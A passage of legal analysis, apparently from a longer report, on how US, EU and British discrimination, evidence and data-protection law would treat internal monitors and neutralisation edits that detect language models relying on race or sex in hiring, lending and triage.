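Neutralising race and sex in every application from the first day largely avoids the objection in *Ricci*, because no applicant has yet received a result that the employer could take away. The Court also said there that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Neutralising resembles removing names from résumés, and it fits better than balancing outcomes with the colour-blind approach that the CFPB and FTC now favour.

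A serious counter-argument is that, although the formula is the same for everyone, its effect depends on where each applicant lies along the race or sex direction. If the model favours women, neutralising lowers women's scores and raises men's. Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A rejected woman could argue that the software adjusted her score on the basis of sex.

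The employer's best answer is that it never used any other score. If the model only ever runs with sex neutralised, there is no original score to adjust, and the edit stops the model from adding or subtracting points for sex. This seems the stronger argument, but it weakens if the employer first computes the ordinary score and then replaces it. It weakens much more if the employer balances the results by choosing the midpoint, or correcting the scores afterwards, so that equal shares of each group pass.

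The edit must also do what the employer claims. The Gemma-3 12B results showed that it can raise acceptance rates for reasons other than removing bias. If the sex direction also encodes experience, the edit changes how the model treats a legitimate qualification. An employer should build the direction from matched pairs, test that qualifications still have the same effect, and record that the edit was meant to stop the model from using sex. No court is known to have ruled on such an edit.

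### What a court would need before admitting a score

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an expert testify only if the party calling them shows that, more likely than not, the testimony will help, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards governing its use, and whether the relevant experts accept it.

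A presence probe, however accurate, would probably fail at the outset because it shows only that the model encoded race, while the court needs to know whether race affected the decision. The opposing lawyer could cite the debate over X-ray models, where race was detectable in networks that showed no clear signs of using it.

A reliance score at least addresses the right question, but its biggest gap is the lack of a known error rate. An expert would need results from matched pairs for the same model, prompt and type of job, with error rates for each group. They would also have to justify the neutral point, show that random directions and same-sex name changes have much smaller effects, and explain why the edit didn't produce unrealistic activations. Published accuracy for another model would not be enough, because some of these measurements transfer badly between models. There is also no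 professional standard for such a test yet, and no general agreement that one method is best.

The other side's expert must be able to repeat the measurement, which requires the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings and the application as the model received it. Suppliers update and retire models within months, while lawsuits take years, so the company has to preserve all of this when it makes the decision or arrange for the developer to do so.

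Courts are more familiar with matched-pair evidence than with readings of a model's internals. Civil-rights groups have long sent pairs of testers to landlords, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982) that a tester who receives false information about housing can sue. Judges and jurors can easily understand that the same model rejected an application under one name and accepted it under another. An expert would do best to present that result first and use the internal reading to explain it. When cues to the protected attribute appear throughout the file and can't be swapped without changing other relevant facts, the expert would have to rely more on the internal reading, and a judge would have more reason to exclude it.

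Even admissible evidence has to meet the civil standard of proof, which is more likely than not. An alarm that is right a quarter of the time is well below that standard by itself. An alarm confirmed by a second, independent check might meet it, since about 81% of such alarms were right in the two-stage example.

Pooled scores may be more useful in court than any individual alarm. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once the government proves a pattern of intentional discrimination, the employer must show that it turned down each rejected applicant in the affected group for lawful reasons. Pooled scores could help prove such a pattern even though they can't identify its victims. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the pattern was intentional, and the dates in the employer's alarm log might be their best evidence of that.

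## What would European and British law require and allow?

Evidence that a model relied on a protected attribute would probably count for more in European and British courts than in American ones, because direct discrimination does not require intent. Once a claimant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it. But running a race or disability monitor creates sensitive data about every applicant, and data-protection law permits that only under narrow conditions.

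### Direct discrimination without a bad motive

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a council had directly discriminated on grounds of sex by letting people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so when Peter James and his wife, both 61, went to the council's pool, she got in free and he paid 75p. The council had only wanted to help pensioners, but this was still direct discrimination because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

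The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The EU's equality directives define it in nearly the same way, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer is liable without proof of fault. Whether a company knew what its model was doing therefore matters much less than in America. A model that lowers women's scores resembles the council's pricing rule, even if nobody wrote the model's rule down.

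An employer could still argue that the comparison fails because a model isn't a person. Where no rule is openly discriminatory, British courts ask what influenced the person who made the decision, consciously or not. The legal scholars Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth have argued that many biased algorithms still discriminate directly. British appeal courts do not appear to have ruled on this for a language model.

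Under *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999) and later cases, a protected characteristic need only have had a significant influence on the decision, meaning more than a trivial one, so reliance can be enough even if it didn't change the outcome. The Equality Act forbids discrimination in an employer's arrangements for choosing whom to hire as well as in the choice itself. Applicant B in the earlier example lost 0.6 from her margin because of her sex, but the model would have rejected her anyway. She might win her case but receive less money than someone who would otherwise have been hired. German law caps compensation at three months' pay for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination, and the Court of Justice accepted a cap of that kind in *Draehmpaehl* (1997).

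The rules differ by attribute and sector. EU directives forbid race and sex discrimination in both employment and services such as lending, but they cover age and disability only in employment. Many countries' own laws go further. British law covers all four attributes in both sectors, but lets lenders take age into account. Under both systems, employers may justify even direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. A monitor's alarm about age is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than an alarm about race.

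### Which kind of discrimination a proxy involves

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants passed a promotion test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the difference. A claimant could therefore bring an indirect discrimination case on group pass rates alone, and a monitor reading that showed no reliance on a protected attribute would not defeat it.

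An employer can often justify indirect discrimination but almost never direct discrimination by race or sex. British courts generally treat the use of a proxy as direct discrimination only if the proxy corresponds exactly to the protected characteristic. Pension age did in *James*, because the law set different pension ages for men and women. Men play softball too, so a test showing that softball lowers an applicant's score would normally support only a claim of indirect discrimination.

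If the softball effect instead disappears when the monitor neutralises the model's representation of sex, that suggests the model marked the applicant down because softball indicated that she was a woman. This is much closer to direct discrimination, so an internal reading could determine whether the employer is allowed to offer a justification at all. Input tests cannot separate the two routes as clearly. However, the claimant's expert would first have to rule out that the representation of sex is entangled with a legitimate factor.

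EU law may be more flexible about proxies. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company mounted meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at normal height elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that, even though the woman who complained was not Roma, the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents.

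### Could a flag shift the burden of proof?

Under the EU directives and section 136 of the Equality Act, a claimant must first prove facts from which a court could conclude that discrimination occurred. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021) that the claimant must prove these facts on the balance of probabilities. Proving only that she is a woman and was rejected is not enough. If the claimant meets this burden, the employer loses unless it proves that the characteristic played no part in the decision.

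An alarm alone would rarely be enough, as in an American court, but it might be if an independent second check confirmed it, especially if the same application succeeds under another name. The log might also combine with other facts, such as a wide gap in interview rates or a recruiter who can't explain the rejection.

The second stage would be difficult for an employer that understands little about its model. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish case, the pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less on average. The Court of Justice made the employer prove that the system didn't discriminate. A court could treat a model's unexplained rejections the same way.

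A low reliance score could help the employer at that stage, but it can't prove much alone, because a monitor can miss real reliance. A monitor built on the race features in the clinical tests would have missed it. The employer would need to show that its monitor catches known cases, and that changing the names and other cues on this application doesn't change the outcome.

Courts may be able to consider the monitor's readings even if collecting them broke data-protection law. On June 18, 2026, in a German employment case, the Court of Justice allowed judges to consider unlawfully collected personal data as long as they use no more of it than necessary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that national courts may…*. An employer could therefore face a fine for running the monitor and then lose a discrimination case because of the monitor's log.

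### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or set priorities among emergency patients as high-risk. It divides duties between providers, which develop a system and supply it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. An employer that builds its own screening tool from a downloaded model is probably both. The act doesn't require anyone to read activations, but a monitor could help with several duties in the amended text. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out that text in full.

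| Duty | Who has it | What a monitor could add |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance: examine datasets for biases that could lead to discrimination, and mitigate them | Provider | Its matched pairs and attribute directions can serve as tests before launch |
| Logging: record events that help to identify risks, and keep the logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer | Alarms and the results of second checks |
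| Human oversight: let people detect anomalies and override the output | Provider designs it, deployer assigns the people | A reason to look at a particular decision |
| Deployer monitoring: watch the system in use and report risks | Deployer | Evidence that reliance has grown for one job or prompt |
| Post-market monitoring: review experience from use and correct problems | Provider | Pooled scores from many customers |

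A live monitor fits the data governance duty least well, because that duty concerns the data used to train and test the system, and the monitor starts running after launch. It fits the testing duty better, because providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand, and defining an alarm threshold beforehand is also good practice. Under the act's provisions on human oversight, reviewers should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness does not reliably prevent this, since the professionals in the Italian and German experiment followed a biased model despite a warning.

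A monitor could also trigger new obligations. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use of the system. Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately. The act's definition of a serious incident includes an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so one confirmed case of race discrimination might qualify.

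An employer can't suspend its hiring system for each of the 490 false alarms in the earlier example, so it should decide in advance how many confirmed cases, or what pooled score, would trigger a report. Deployers only have to monitor on the basis of the provider's instructions, so they would have little to do if those instructions never mentioned reliance. Banks can meet the monitoring duty through their existing governance rules. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance on post-market monitoring among the documents the Commission must publish, and that guidance may show how much detail regulators expect.

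Equality bodies could also see some of these records. The 2026 amendment lets them obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which can demand these from the provider or deployer. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, nevertheless counts the new wording among the changes that weaken or complicate oversight.

### The new dates

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union nine days earlier, delayed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028.

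Triage software could fall under either date. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, puts emergency-department software in the first group if it ranks patients without clinical assessment or diagnosis. A model that judges urgency from a nurse's notes seems to be doing clinical assessment, so it is more likely to count as a medical device and fall under the later date.

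Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that lawfully placing one unit on the market before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore launch a screening tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties by leaving its design unchanged. This would discourage the vendor from adding neutralisation later, in case that counted as a significant change. Equality law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, apply to these systems throughout.

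### Inferred race as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data about health, or data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. It does not cover sex or age. A monitor for sex needs an ordinary legal basis and the usual safeguards, so it is much easier to run lawfully than a monitor for race or disability.

A probe's estimate of race is an inference, and the Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 to cover inferences. The leading case, *OT* (2022), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations of interests appeared online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* recounts that the declarations included information about a person's spouse or partner. The court held that Article 9 applied because a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. Baker McKenzie's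 *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* summarises the rule as covering data from which someone could deduce a protected characteristic.

Under two later judgments, an employer can't avoid Article 9 by saying that its race probe is often wrong or that it only wanted to prevent discrimination. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whatever the company's purpose. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the customer might have bought them for somebody else.

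In July 2026 the EU court ruled that data about doping violations in sport is not necessarily health data, according to MLex's *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026). The ruling may support an argument that a vague cue in a résumé is not sensitive data, but it is unlikely to support the same argument for a probe trained specifically to separate racial groups.

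Taken literally, the *OT* reasoning could make almost every résumé sensitive, because names suggest ethnicity and the screening model represents that association. Courts have not gone that far. But the monitor makes the possible inference explicit by attaching a number to a person. Discarding the number and keeping only the change in the margin reduces the risk without removing it. If the model is known to favour Black candidates, a log entry showing that race lowered someone's score suggests that the person isn't Black.

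### Does the bias exception cover live applicants?

The AI Act has its own exception for finding bias, which originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. The exception already applies, although the duties it is meant to support start much later. The amendment's recitals describe bias detection as a substantial public interest, which is one of the grounds in Article 9 of the GDPR.

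An organisation may process sensitive data only "exceptionally", when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control access to it, keep it from other parties, document why it was needed, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends.

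Suppose a retailer wants to run a race probe on each of 100,000 applicants a year and hold every decision that seems to depend on race. Matched-pair tests on invented applicants use synthetic data, so the retailer would have to explain why these tests aren't enough. It could also resubmit each real application under a fixed panel of names from several groups. This would show whether the answer changes with the name, without estimating the applicant's race, so the probe looks unnecessary where names are the main cue. The retailer has a stronger case for the probe if cues to race are scattered through the file and it can show that its other tests missed them.

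The ban on access by other parties complicates the monitoring of rented models, because two companies handle the race reading if the developer computes it and sends it to the employer. They could argue that the developer is only processing data on the employer's instructions, or the developer could return just an alarm. For a vendor that supplies a high-risk hiring tool, the relevant part of Article 4a refers to the data-governance duty, which is about datasets. The broader wording on possible biases covers deployers and providers of other systems, so the employer has a stronger legal case than its vendor for monitoring live decisions.

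Deletion is manageable if the monitor erases each reading within seconds. The monitor can meet the six-month logging duty by recording that an alarm occurred and how the second check ended. Reading the race of every applicant indefinitely is harder to reconcile with the word "exceptionally". The National Law Review reports that when the EU's data-protection authorities commented on the proposal in January 2026, they wanted such processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited.

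Article 4a can reasonably be read to allow a monitor for a limited period, or on a random sample, after synthetic tests have suggested a problem they can't resolve. Permanent monitoring of everyone probably isn't allowed unless the employer regularly shows that nothing less intrusive works. Consent is a poor substitute because applicants may feel unable to refuse, and refusals would leave gaps in the results.

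### Automated decisions and the applicant's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*). By the same reasoning, a vendor's screening score could be an automated decision if recruiters interview only the people it ranks highly. If a reviewer checked only flagged cases, the scores in unflagged cases could still be automated decisions.

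Article 22 is stricter still about automated decisions based on sensitive data, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A monitor that estimates race and automatically replaces the answer may fall under this rule. Article 4a mentions correcting bias but doesn't clearly authorise changing one applicant's result, so sending the case to a person is safer.

An applicant subject to an automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, but that the company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court added that it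 could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to what a matched-pair test measures.

Whether the applicant could demand the monitor's output depends on which part she asks for:

- Her own stored scores and alarms are very likely personal data, and she has a general right to a copy of her data even if a person made the decision.
- The attribute direction, midpoint and threshold come from other people's applications or invented ones. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled in June 2026 that a credit bureau's statistical parameters are not personal data on their own, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. The same would probably hold here.
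- If the company claims a trade secret, it can't simply refuse. It must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing rights, as Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* notes.

A monitor that deleted everything immediately would protect privacy but leave the applicant without evidence. Equality law gives her some help. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected candidate has no right to see the employer's file on the person it hired, but that refusing all information can count towards a presumption of discrimination.

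The AI Act separately gives people the right to ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of that decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right also covers decisions that aren't fully automated, so it would reach many that a recruiter formally approved. It is not in the postponed chapter, but the rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so applicants can probably make little use of it before then.

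### The British position

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the act covers a British company if people in the EU use its system's output. The UK's own version of the GDPR governs data protection. Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022), a note by British barristers, mentions that *OT* came after Brexit. British courts may therefore consider the judgment but need not follow it.

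The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, takes a somewhat narrower view of inference. Under its guidance, a list of surnames isn't sensitive just because some of them suggest an ethnicity, but it becomes sensitive if an organisation uses the names to infer ethnicity. A race probe's output would count as sensitive under this test, because the probe is used to infer race.

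Britain has an exception for equality monitoring in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018. It lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to check whether groups are treated equally, but it doesn't cover processing for decisions about a particular person. An employer could therefore pool the monitor's race readings across applicants to test its model, but could not rely on this exception to put one applicant's rejection on hold. It would need another ground for that, perhaps the one for processing necessary to meet employment-law obligations. A lender has no such ground, so it would find race alarms on individual applications harder to justify.

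The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most ordinary legal grounds. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data. A lender whose automated system uses no sensitive data therefore falls under the looser rules, but adding a race monitor that can change the outcome may bring its decisions back under the old restrictions.

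When the ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools in 2024, it also criticised some for estimating applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. It concluded that these estimates were too inaccurate for monitoring bias and preferred asking candidates directly. That criticism applies better to group statistics than to a reliance monitor, which is meant to detect how the model represents an applicant, even when the model is wrong, as with the chatbot that suggested dresses to a man. An employer would still have to persuade the regulator of this difference, so the safest course is to build and test the monitor on invented applicants or on volunteers who have stated their ethnicity.

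Public bodies have a stronger reason to check for bias, because the Equality Act requires them to consider how their work affects equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty when it used live facial recognition. The force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias, partly because the manufacturer kept the training data secret. A National Health Service hospital that bought a triage model would also have to check it for bias. It could use matched-pair tests and, if the supplier allowed access, readings from inside the model. If the supplier refused access, the hospital would still have to check.
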